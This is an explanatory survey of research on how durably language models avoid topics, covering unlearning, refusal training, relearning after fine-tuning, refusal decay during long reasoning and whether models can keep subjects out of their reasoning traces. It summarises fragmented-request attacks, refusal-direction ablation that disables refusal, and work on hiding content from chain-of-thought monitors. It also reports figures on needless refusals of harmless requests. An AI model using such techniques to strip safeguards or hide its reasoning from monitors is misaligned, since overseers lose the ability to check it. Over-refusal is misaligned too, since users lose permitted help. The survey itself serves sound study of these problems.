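# Durability of trained topic avoidance in language models

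## What does it mean for a model to avoid a topic, and for the avoidance to last?

A language model avoids a topic when it has been trained not to discuss it, reason about it or retain knowledge of it. Companies don't want their chatbots to explain how to build weapons, and emerging privacy rules may give people a right to have a model forget them. The avoidance lasts if it holds up after release, as people reword their questions and sometimes train the model further. This is harder to achieve than avoidance on the day of release.

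### How a model gets its knowledge and its habits

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, based on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which already contains most of the finished product's knowledge.

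After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small dataset. They may give the model good answers to imitate, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Most refusals come from this stage. By the time anyone trains a model to avoid a topic, it has usually already learned about that topic in pretraining.

Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

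### One fictional author, four kinds of avoidance

Researchers who study forgetting in models often use fictional people. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with birthplaces, parents' professions and book titles, and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, so they controlled the source of everything the models learned about these authors. Then they tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay, in this case the data about the other authors.

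One of the 200 is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses him as an example. A developer who wants a model to avoid him could mean at least four things.

The model could decline to answer. For example, when a user asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, the model replies that it can't discuss this. Developers produce this behaviour through refusal training, which is fine-tuning on examples of declining a certain kind of request. The training targets the model's reply rather than what it learned about the author.

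A stricter developer also wants Basil kept out of the reasoning trace, and refusal training doesn't ensure that. In the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, censored subjects often come up in the reasoning and are then left out of the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model's traces with its answers on 99 heavily censored topics by counting words related to the prompt. On nearly all of them, the trace has significantly more of these words than the answer, though part of the gap may be because traces tend to be longer.

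Avoidance can also begin in a model's reasoning, before it answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 whose reasoning stops as soon as it starts in 96% of refusals. Forcing the reasoning to stop on harmless requests did little to make the model refuse them, which suggests that the empty reasoning alone does not cause the refusals.

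Developers can train the trace directly by fine-tuning on whole traces instead of answers alone. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes one method, deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples to recall a written safety policy and reason over it, and then trains on rewards from a safety-aware judge model. This may well produce sounder refusals, but it tends to bring the forbidden subject into the trace, because a model has to mention Basil to check whether a question about him breaks the rules. Keeping him out would require training on traces that avoid him entirely.

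Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. If it works on Basil, the model should respond to questions about him like a model that was never trained on information about him. This can be hard to distinguish from refusal from the responses alone. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone can know that the information is gone if a model always abstains when asked about a person.

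Part of their solution is to look at probabilities as well as replies. For each question, they divide the average probability the model gives to several false answers by the probability it gives to a reworded true one, adjusting both for length. If the true answer is still much more likely than the false ones, the model still has the knowledge, whatever it writes. They then compare these ratios with those of a "retain model", which they trained only on the retain set, so it never saw the authors in the forget set.

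That retain model is also a small example of the most thorough avoidance, where the model never forms the concept. Data filtering aims for this by leaving documents on the subject out of the training data from the start. Basil seems easy to filter out because he exists only in 20 questions and answers. However, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a retain model frequently gave correct answers about authors absent from its training, including some answers that looked hard to guess. This is probably because the missing authors resemble the ones that remained.

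So leaving a document out of the training data does not guarantee that the model won't learn the idea. A real subject is harder to exclude than Basil, since mentions of it may be scattered across the internet in many languages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours; one man's biography is a very narrow subject.

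In practice, developers mix these methods. OpenAI's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which grew over several releases because a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors with creatures in them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company dropped the reward and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training too early to benefit, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in the coding tool Codex, and published a command for users who wanted the goblins back. Such an instruction is not trained avoidance, because it leaves the weights, and the habit in them, unchanged.

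### What it means for avoidance to last

Durability is the share of the avoidance left after a stated stress. If a model avoids the topic on a share A₀ of test questions before the stress, and on a share A₁ afterwards, then:

durability = A₁ / A₀

Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 questions about Basil, but only 45 after someone fine-tunes it on a thousand cookery recipes. Its durability against a thousand recipes is 45/90, or 0.5. Its durability against two thousand recipes, or against a cleverly worded question, is unknown.

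The stresses that matter most are these:

- *Long reasoning.* The model writes a long trace before it answers, and the avoidance has to survive every step.
- *Paraphrase.* The user asks about "the writer from Kuwait City born in 1956" and leaves out the name.
- *Fine-tuning.* Someone trains the model further. They may intend to undo the avoidance, or they may have no such intention and be using ordinary data, in which case the term is benign fine-tuning.
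- *Relearning.* Unlearned facts about Basil return after further training, sometimes on data that does not contain them.
- *Re-derivation.* The model works out who Basil was from other things it still knows, with no new training.

A durability test also needs to specify the amount of stress, since fine-tuning for ten steps is a very different test from fine-tuning for ten thousand. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Few Steps Further* against treating resistance to a fixed amount of fine-tuning as durable protection. Qi et al. (2025) had already found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that evaluations easily mislead people into thinking safeguards are more durable than they are, and they recommend limiting each claim to narrow, well-defined conditions.

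When avoidance means forgetting knowledge, measuring it depends on how the model scored before it learned the material. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) extends the fictional-author test to reasoning models by adding reasoning traces to the questions and answers. One of its measures is word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.40 on the forget-set questions before it had seen any of the fictional authors, presumably because biographical answers share a lot of wording, and 0.74 after training on them. Perfect forgetting on this measure would therefore mean a return to about 0.40. An unlearned model that scores 0.45 has lost nearly everything it learned, though a reader who expected zero would think it had kept more than half.

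A stress test can also make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. Some researchers test unlearning by quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses both quantization and relearning to check whether measures of forgetting can be trusted. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) does the same for 20 such measures, and points out that quantization can make a model write worse in general. Word-overlap scores then fall even if the model still has the knowledge. A durability score is therefore useful only with a check that the model still works on everything else.

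The size of the test also matters. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) still uses the fictional authors and runs its robustness tests on the smallest forget set, which covers two authors and 40 questions, so each question moves the result by 2.5 percentage points. Results on two authors also may not carry over to twenty. In the *R-TOFU* experiments, Yoon and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" about the authors in the forget set and scored how well its answers hid information about them. The score was 0.92 out of 1 for two authors, 0.77 for ten and 0.26 for twenty.

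### Why one test does not stand in for another

The 0.92 score covers only the final answers. For the same model, trained on the same two authors, the score for forgetting in the reasoning trace was 0.08. The training computed its penalty on the final answer and ignored the trace, so it did not push the model to change its reasoning. The model still worked through the biography in its trace and then answered that it did not know. A test of the answers alone would have wrongly indicated that the model had unlearned the material.

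Training reliably changes only what its objective measures, and any other change happens by chance. A trained model will therefore tend to do well on tests that resemble the objective. Tests that elicit the same knowledge in other ways can give quite different results, and there are examples of this for most of those methods.

- *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examines a model whose makers had trained it to forget Harry Potter. It did about as well as the original model on trivia about the books, and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) recovered the knowledge from it about equally well too.
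- Yoon and colleagues, in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, compared three unlearning methods on names like Basil's. The one called SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, and it was also the most vulnerable to relearning. Fine-tuning on questions about *other* authors' names brought the forgotten ones back in full.
- O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered certain biology out of the pretraining data. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, yet could still use the same information when it appeared in the prompt.

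The SCRUB result is the hardest of these to reconcile with using a single test. The method that did best on suppression did worst on relearning, so a quick check of suppression can't be relied on even as a rough guide to durability. The comparison covered only three methods on a model with seven billion weights, which is too little evidence to conclude that fast suppression *causes* fragility.

### Agents that an AI should never model

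Some people in AI safety want much stricter avoidance than any of these experiments attempts. In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI that thought hard about alien civilisations might end up running a hostile mind inside itself, or give in to a threat it had worked out on its own. Since no known task requires a limited AI to think about such minds, he would have designers build the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period".

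The supposed threat is called acausal extortion. Unlike ordinary extortion, it requires no contact between the extorter and the victim. *Is acausal extortion possible?* describes it in outline as one agent influencing another through a negative incentive, which is possible because the victim models the extorter. The victim predicts that some distant agent would punish it for failing to act in a certain way, so it complies. A victim that never models the extorter has no threat to respond to.

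Refusing to discuss a distant agent would not stop an AI from modelling it. Filtering the idea out of the training data would do more to prevent this, but the AI would also have to avoid rediscovering it. Arbital concedes that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally run into the idea, for instance while considering why humans have seen no sign of alien life.

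## Does a refusal survive long reasoning?

On most prompts, long reasoning doesn't change whether a model refuses. On the rest, some models comply more often after reasoning and others refuse more often. The hardest cases are requests whose meaning becomes clear only while the model is reasoning.

### The original case for reasoning first

A chat model without a reasoning trace has to refuse or comply in the first words of its reply. Refusal training mostly affects those words, a weakness that researchers call shallow safety alignment. A model that reasons first could in principle detect a trick and recall the relevant rule before answering.

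OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes this argument for the company's first reasoning models. It attributes bad refusals partly to models having to respond instantly and partly to their having to infer the rules from labelled examples. Deliberative alignment instead teaches the model the written policy itself. To make the training examples, developers put the relevant policy in the prompt of a reasoning model that has had no safety training, collect its reasoning and answers, and filter them. They then delete the policy from the prompts, so that a model trained on the examples has to recall it.

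OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted malicious requests better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, and also refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its reasoning, so the comparison can't show what the reasoning contributed. Measuring that requires keeping the model the same and varying its reasoning trace.

### Where the decision forms

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on four open models. Three had learned to reason by distillation, or imitating the reasoning traces of a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with deliberative alignment. Each model wrote five traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

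If the reasoning trace had no effect on the answer, answers that share a trace would vary as much as answers from different traces. But if a model writes two traces for a prompt, and always refuses after the first and always complies after the second, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.5 overall and 0 within each trace.

The real models fell between these extremes. In a distilled DeepSeek model built on Llama, the average standard deviation was 0.212 for a given prompt and 0.108 for a given trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003. Outcomes varied less once the trace was fixed, so the trace does affect the outcome. But GPT-OSS-20B varied little even when only the prompt was fixed. For nearly every prompt, it reached the same verdict whatever it wrote in its trace. It may decide early, but it could also reason its way to the same verdict each time.

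Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the trace the decision forms. For each of two models, they picked 32 prompts on which the trace clearly drove the outcome. They cut each trace after each sentence in turn and had the model finish ten times from each cut. If the ten completions reach different outcomes, the decision is still open. This variation dropped sharply early in the DeepSeek model's traces, often after a single sentence, but shrank gradually in GPT-OSS-20B's.

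The early collapse can make a refusal depend on trivial wording. For one prompt about identity theft, the researchers took two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning and had the DeepSeek model continue 15 times from each. The average compliance score was 0.98 after one and 0.00 after the other. A second model distilled from the same teacher scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two sentences, so both models may have learned the association by imitating that teacher. Such sensitivity to wording is hard to describe as deliberation. GPT-OSS-20B looks closer to deliberating, but it is larger than the DeepSeek model and was trained differently, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and training.

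The same study also looked for refusal inside the models. Earlier work had found that a single "refusal direction" controls refusal in ordinary chat models. Researchers find it by taking the difference between a model's average internal activity on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Removing this component from chat models disabled refusal and did little other damage. Removing it from the four reasoning models increased harmful compliance in all of them, but less reliably, and the models typically lost 5 to 30% of their scores on ordinary reasoning tests. Refusal seems harder to separate from general ability in a model that reasons, which is a mildly good sign for durability.

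### How much the rest of the trace matters

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the 2024 argument in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They tested four open models on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised to get past refusals, and on 2,885 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. Four classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

A probe trained on the model's internal activity at the first token of the reasoning trace (a token is a word or part of a word) could predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. A similar probe given only the token itself did little better than guessing. The signal becomes strong just as the model finishes reading the prompt, before it has written any reasoning.

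An outcome can be predictable without being fixed, and many prompts are easy enough to judge at a glance. So Ri and colleagues also cut traces short. They sampled eight traces per prompt, kept the first 20% of each, and generated eight answers from that fragment. If a share q of the eight answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement is:

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 for every model, so most fragments led to eight matching answers.

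Another experiment compared 32 answers per prompt with and without reasoning. The majority verdict stayed the same for 70 to 97% of prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more after reasoning, with harmful and harmless requests alike, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, so the changes did not reflect better judgement. Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point changed little.

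The traces often look more thoughtful than this. Three frontier models labelled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, and 15 to 34% of the traces contained at least one change of mind. The researchers then generated 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after. Between 71 and 92% of the changes had no significant effect on the answers. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does happen, but rarely.

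This seems to conflict with the gradual decisions that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B. The choice of prompts probably explains the difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts on which the reasoning trace determined the outcome, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands, and on most of those it does not. A model can weigh a few borderline requests sentence by sentence and decide the rest immediately.

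Neither study included the largest commercial models, so OpenAI's finding that o1 gave fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals could still be right. But GPT-OSS-20B had the same kind of training, and reasoning reduced its harmful answers while increasing its needless refusals.

Deliberative alignment can also be done by training a small model to imitate the policy-based reasoning of a larger one. A further weakness of this form is that the small model can give both safe and unsafe answers to the same harmful prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested six such models and sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The model's internal activity for unsafe answers was also closer to that of the model before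 safety training.

The researchers used this to choose the answer least like the old model from each set of eight. Successful attacks fell by an average of 28 to 35% on three benchmarks, and scores fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test. The new reasoning seems to partly cover the old behaviour without replacing it. This also means a test that samples each prompt once can easily misjudge how firm a refusal is.

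### How reasoning can wear a refusal down

Some models seem to recognise a harmful request throughout their reasoning and then comply anyway. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe on 256 examples to tell refusals from normal answers, then applied it at every position in the reasoning trace. In many models with weak safety training, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the refusal score rose early to about the level seen in well-aligned models and stayed there until the last few tokens, a fixed marker that closes the trace, where it fell sharply. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which do better on safety tests, showed little or no drop.

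Reasoning seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Switching off a few per cent of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%, though switching off many can make a model's writing incoherent.

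Their more practical repair is to select the training data. They ranked about 40,000 safety examples by how far the refusal score fell between the plateau and the end of the trace, and fine-tuned on the 700 with the largest falls. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in an eight-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in a seven-billion-parameter one. Training on the full set lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%, so the 700 examples achieved most of the reduction. The main results do not include needless refusals, so it is unclear whether the repair makes them more common.

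This probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so a high score could mean that the model has recognized a harmful request rather than that it is about to refuse. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on what the model eventually did, and could often predict compliance from the first token. That result fits better with a model that notices the harm but was never very likely to refuse than with one whose firm intention to refuse vanishes at the last moment.

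The visible text can drift as well. *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "snowball effect" in which a small slip in the reasoning grows with each step. The researchers studied DeepSeek-R1-7B and a version of it fine-tuned on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of safe reasoning. GPT-4o rated each step from 1 (safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). In traces that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, ratings started below 1.5 on average and often passed 4 by the end. With harmless requests, one misplaced worry could grow into a refusal. The curves show how the drift happens, but they don't measure how often it does, because the researchers selected traces that had gone wrong.

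Zhu and colleagues blame safety training that contains only flawless reasoning, because a model that never sees a mistake doesn't learn to recover from one. Each of their own 1,000 training examples includes a mistake and its correction. The reasoning first drifts towards compliance in 800 of them and towards a needless refusal in the other 200.

This worked well on DeepSeek-R1-7B. The success rate of attacks with disguised prompts fell from 26.0 to 9.0%, while refusals of harmless prompts on the XSTest benchmark rose only from 16.8 to 18.0%. When the same model was trained on STAR-1, 17.3% of attacks succeeded and it refused 42.0% of harmless prompts. Most safety training for reasoning models has a much worse trade-off. Ri and colleagues tested nine other defences on four models, and none improved both measures on any model. One of them cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from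 86.9 to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0 to 44.6%.

### Deciding before the reasoning starts

If reasoning wears refusals down, a developer could have the model decide first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that three distilled DeepSeek models were much safer with reasoning switched off. They used this to build a training method called PreSafe:

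1. They record which requests a safe model refuses. The safe model can be the same model with its reasoning off.
2. They train a small classifier on these decisions, so that it can estimate how likely the safe model would be to refuse a new request.
3. They train the reasoning model to match those estimates from its internal activity on the prompt alone, before it writes any reasoning. At the same time it learns from examples to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason through harmless ones.

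The classifier is only needed in training. Across six models, PreSafe cut the success rate of attacks on a hard set of disguised prompts from 51–64% to 14–25%. Much of this drop comes from the early signal. In one model, the same fine-tuning left the success rate at 53.6% without the signal and 18.8% with it. The two models tested on mathematics and science afterwards scored about as well as before. A model that refuses this way writes no trace, which also keeps the subject out of its reasoning.

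Needless refusals increased only modestly overall. On 500 everyday requests, refusals rose from 4.0 to 11.4% in the smallest DeepSeek model and from 9.0 to 13.8% in the Skywork model, but fell slightly in the two Qwen3 models. Models trained with R2D, a rival method that teaches them to assess safety while they reason, refused between 37 and 72% of the same requests. Everyday requests are an easy test, and harmless questions that sound dangerous would probably have shown a larger increase in needless refusals.

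### Requests that only reasoning reveals

If a model decides whether to refuse before it reasons, it can use only what it understood from reading the prompt, and some requests take work to understand. Suppose a model must not discuss Basil, the fictional author from Kuwait City. A long document contains a writer's birthplace on one page and a question about that writer's parents on another, and the user asks only that the model put the information together. The model has to work out what the question is before it can recognise it as forbidden.

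Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested this with 100 harmful requests. Each appeared in four forms: stated outright, split into two fragments, split into a chain of three, and split into four with one connecting idea left unstated. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question. A judge model counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful purpose.

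When the request was stated outright, fifteen models gave safe answers 100% of the time with no surrounding text and 95% of the time when the request sat inside 64,000 tokens of unrelated books. When the request was split into fragments, safe answers averaged 55% across the different fragmented forms with no surrounding text and 42% inside the long text.

In the long documents, GPT-5.2 stayed safe on 75 to 82% of the fragmented requests, but Gemini 3 Flash did so on 2 to 14%. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

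A model that loses track of the fragments can't serve the request, so confusion would make its answers look safer. Fu and colleagues also split up harmless requests in the same way, and GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed 95 to 100% of them. In long documents, it correctly assembled every harmless request split into four fragments, but gave safe answers to only 40% of the harmful ones.

Safety training on reasoning narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The table compares a distilled DeepSeek model with two safety-tuned versions of it, one tuned with STAR-1 and the other with SafePATH, which uses a short safety reminder at the start of the trace. The first five rows show the percentage of safe answers, and the last shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

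| Form of the request | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | with SafePATH | with STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 72.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Two fragments | 29.0 | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| Chain of three | 26.3 | 84.0 | 52.0 |
| Four, one link unstated | 47.5 | 85.0 | 57.0 |
| Average of fragmented forms | 34.2 | 82.3 | 55.0 |
| Harmless prompts (needless refusals) | 1.6 | 41.2 | 36.4 |

Both tuned versions would score perfectly on a test of plainly stated requests, but on fragmented requests the other version gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as SafePATH. SafePATH's better score may partly reflect general caution, since it refused four in ten harmless prompts. The untuned model's 47.5% on the hardest form probably doesn't reflect caution, since a model of that size may fail to put four fragments together.

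### When more reasoning helps

Extra reasoning helps most when requests are fragmented. Fu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B. When requests were fragmented across long documents, safe answers rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. In short prompts, they rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high.

The smaller model's traces suggest why. At low effort, in 16,000-token documents, 73% of its answers came from traces in which it pieced together the request without recognising it as harmful. This fell to 13% at high effort. In another 10% of cases, the model gave a warning and then complied.

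So reasoning strengthens a refusal when it uncovers something the model could not see at the start. When a request is plain from the start, the model can already refuse, and further reasoning mostly gives it chances to drift away from refusing. PreSafe suits these plain requests. With fragmented requests, the model needs to check again once it has worked out what the user wants, and an early decision to go ahead could even interfere with that check. Chen and colleagues did not test fragmented requests, so it is unclear how much of PreSafe's benefit would remain.

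The benefit may also depend on how the model learned to reason. The clearest gains from extra reasoning all come from OpenAI's models, o1 and the two GPT-OSS models, and OpenAI trained at least two of these three to reason about its safety policies. In the other models that Ri and colleagues tested, reasoning mostly led to more compliance. Long reasoning therefore seems to help only if training has taught the model to act on what it concludes.

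## Can a model keep a topic out of its own reasoning?

Asking a model to keep something out of its reasoning rarely works. Leading reasoning models follow such requests far less often in their reasoning traces than in their answers. Training works better, and one method has cut leaks in the trace to about 1%. But a model can still use knowledge without writing it in the trace.

### Solving a problem without using a word

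*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, which tests this directly. Each of its 14,076 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a hard science question or a software bug, with an instruction about the reasoning trace. For example, the model might have to solve a genetics problem without writing "chromosome" in its reasoning. Other instructions tell the model to add something, such as a given word at the end of every sentence, or to change its style, for example by reasoning only in lowercase.

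Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, by some of the same researchers, reports compliance rates of 0.1% to 15.4% in the reasoning of 13 leading models. The models often remark in their reasoning that they are breaking the instruction and then keep breaking it, so misunderstanding isn't the cause.

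The later abstract of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, for the machine learning conference ICML, gives Sonnet 4.5 a 5% success rate on instructions like the one about chromosomes. The 2.7% figure is probably an average over every kind of instruction. If so, Sonnet 4.5 is slightly better at leaving words out than at the other tasks.

Larger models comply somewhat more, though the gain tapers off with size. Compliance falls with longer reasoning, harder problems, and more reinforcement learning. In one seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during that training. Telling models that someone is monitoring them raises compliance by at most four percentage points.

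Chen and colleagues also found that traces are harder to control when a model needs them to answer correctly. This makes sense if the model works out its answer in the trace, because a model that has to reason about chromosomes can't easily avoid the word. But OpenAI says it does not yet understand why compliance is so low.

Compliance may not stay low. In April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian, working with the evaluation group METR, found that a small amount of fine-tuning on following instructions about reasoning raised average compliance from 2.9% to 8.8% across four open models. Ordinary development may have a similar effect. Compliance in OpenAI's models rose from 2.6% with GPT-5 to 6.0% with GPT-5.1 and 15.4% with GPT-5.2, but newer Claude models scored lower than older ones. None of the models mentioned here is current.

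Most of this research treats low compliance as reassuring, because a model that can't censor its own reasoning trace can't easily hide misbehaviour from whoever reads it. Low compliance is a problem for developers who want a model to avoid a topic, but training the model to keep that topic out of its reasoning may also teach it to write less informative traces.

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, scored twelve models on two instructions to leave something out and six to add something or change the style. They found some evidence that models good at leaving things out often have reasoning traces that are less useful for monitoring. Models good at the other tasks mostly had more useful traces.

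Leaving things out also seems to be a separate ability. Scores on the two omission tasks had a rank correlation of 0.74 with each other, but an average of −0.29 with scores on the other six tasks. These estimates are rough because they come from two omission tasks and twelve models, but they are a good reason not to judge a model's topic avoidance by its overall CoT-Control score.

The way traces begin may explain part of the difference. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B nearly always start with "Okay", even when the prompt tells them to write in capitals or in Spanish. This opening breaks those style rules at the first word, but it doesn't break a rule against using the word "chromosome".

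### Does the thought go when the word does?

A model that never writes "chromosome" may still discuss the topic by referring to "the structures that carry genes". A pilot study in May 2026 tested for this in two open models, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS-120B, using 150 CoT-Control questions and counting synonyms as failures. Nemotron never produced a reasoning trace free of both the word and its synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120B produced 14.

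A separate language model then measured how far each sentence was in meaning from the forbidden concept. The closest sentence was at a distance of about 0.78 in the clean traces and about 0.65 in traces that broke the rule. Sentences that did not mention the concept averaged about 0.9, so even the clean traces seemed to approach it.

This is weak evidence. It comes from 14 traces, and it compares the closest sentence in each trace with an average sentence, so some gap would appear whatever the model was doing. The forbidden words were also central to the questions, and any correct solution to a genetics problem will be close in meaning to "chromosomes". The measure also covers only the text, not what happened inside the model.

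In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked models with seven or eight billion parameters to describe a scene, such as the Arctic, without mentioning a concept, such as a white bear. They trained probes to detect 17 such concepts in the models' internal activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer with the largest effect, the average probe score was 0.79 when the model left the concept out as instructed, 0.76 when the prompt asked for the concept, and 0.16 when the prompt did not bring it up.

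That layer is close to the model's input, so much of the signal may come from the word "bear" in the instruction. The score was still 0.66 when the instruction described the concept without naming it, but a description also puts the concept in the prompt. The models' own descriptions are better evidence. They were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than descriptions written with no such instruction. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

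*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude models to copy out a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured the models' internal activity as they wrote. Most of the models still represented that word more strongly than other unrelated words, though less strongly than when told to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, the signal faded by the final layer, so it had little effect on the output.

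In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) cite a broader study with a different result. When models in that study were told not to think about a concept, it became no easier to detect than one never mentioned.

Even if the broader study is right, copying a sentence is an easy test. The sentence has nothing to do with aquariums, so the model can copy it without thinking about them. A model solving a genetics problem, however, needs its concept of a chromosome, and none of these experiments shows a model doing without a concept it needs.

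### What unlearning leaves in the trace

Unlike an instruction, unlearning changes a model's weights, so it could in principle remove a subject from both the reasoning trace and the answer. Often the subject disappears only from the answer, as happened with the fictional authors in the R-TOFU tests.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tested whether unlearning keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model's reasoning. They applied RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the data to be forgotten, to two distilled DeepSeek models. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and had OpenAI's o3-mini judge the reasoning traces. A trace counted as leaking if it added relevant facts, ruled out a wrong option or pointed towards the right one.

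After RMU, the models answered about 31% of the questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But 19.7% of the smaller model's reasoning traces and 31.2% of the larger model's still leaked. Making the smaller model start with an empty trace hardly helped, because it did not reliably stop the model from reasoning.

Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, also scrambles the model's activity on its *reasoning* about the forget set, while training the model on worked mathematics problems to protect its general reasoning. All figures in the table are percentages.

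| | Before unlearning | RMU | R²MU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eight-billion-parameter model* | | | |
| Traces that leak | 72.5 | 19.7 | 1.0 |
| Correct answers on hazardous topics | 61.8 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| Correct answers in mathematics (MATH-500) | 86.0 | 86.4 | 84.2 |
| *Fourteen-billion-parameter model* | | | |
| Traces that leak | 86.5 | 31.2 | 0.0 |
| Correct answers on hazardous topics | 75.7 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
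| Correct answers in mathematics (MATH-500) | 93.8 | 72.9 | 91.0 |

Without the mathematics training, the smaller model leaked just as rarely but scored zero on all three reasoning tests. Training a model not to reason about one subject can evidently stop it from reasoning about anything. Even with the mathematics training, the smaller model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 53% to 46%, about as much as with RMU. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the leaks return after further fine-tuning.

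Famous people may be harder to remove. Maharjan and Liu (*ShadowBench*, 2026) used three unlearning methods to make Qwen3-8B forget Elon Musk. Each test question gave one fact about Musk without naming him and asked the model to pick out another fact about the same person. The model answered all of these questions correctly before unlearning and still got 58 to 69% right afterwards. Musk's name appeared in its reasoning traces on 90 to 94% of the questions after unlearning. With more unlearning, the name disappeared from the traces only when the model was breaking down in general.

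Other repairs work on the trace more directly. *REDaCT* (2026) describes a detector that checks a finished trace sentence by sentence. If it finds a leak, the method keeps the reasoning before that point, replaces the rest with a learned corrective signal, and has the model write a new continuation. It then checks the answer too. This could produce clean traces, but the model has to write the leak before the method can remove it, so the method limits the model's output more than its ability to reason about the topic.

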